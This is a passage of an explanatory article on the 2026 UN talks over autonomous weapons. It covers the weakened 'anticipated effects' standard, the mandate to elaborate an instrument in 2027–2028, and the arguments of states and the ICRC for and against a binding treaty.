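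The final version dropped all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the remaining requirement was that "the use and anticipated effects" of such weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". His words come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and may not match the adopted text exactly.

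The change matters because a weapon's effects can be predictable even when its behaviour is not. If a commander releases an opaque drone over a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, nobody can say which ship it will attack, but the possible effects are limited and clear. A rule about effects would permit this, while a strict rule about how the drone functions might not. In a town, the commander could not anticipate the effects without knowing how the model responds to the people and vehicles there. A rule about effects can therefore protect civilians well if states apply it strictly, but it gives engineers less guidance about what to build and test.

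In November the parties to the convention held a review conference to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference instead gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

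The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. According to A News, it wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It pointed to a resolution that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. The General Assembly does not need consensus, so supporters could start negotiations there. But a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and those most likely to use autonomous weapons might stay out.

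Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, because humanitarian law already applies in full. Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing law. The United States has long taken a similar view of existing law. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding rules.

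Those who see no need for a new treaty have a good argument. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, and armies must verify targets and take precautions. An autonomous weapon so unpredictable that it strikes civilians and soldiers without distinction is therefore unlawful under existing law.

The case for new rules is that the existing ones leave each army to judge its own weapons, usually in secret, and specify no tests, records or limits on targets. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would have a similar gap unless it defined how predictable a weapon must be, for whom and in what conditions. A single error rate would not work, because a rate that is acceptable against warships could be unacceptable in a village. States could more easily agree on procedures, such as tests in the intended setting, a new review after each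 serious failure and logs that investigators can read. Outsiders would still have trouble checking compliance, because the evidence would mostly be classified software and test results.
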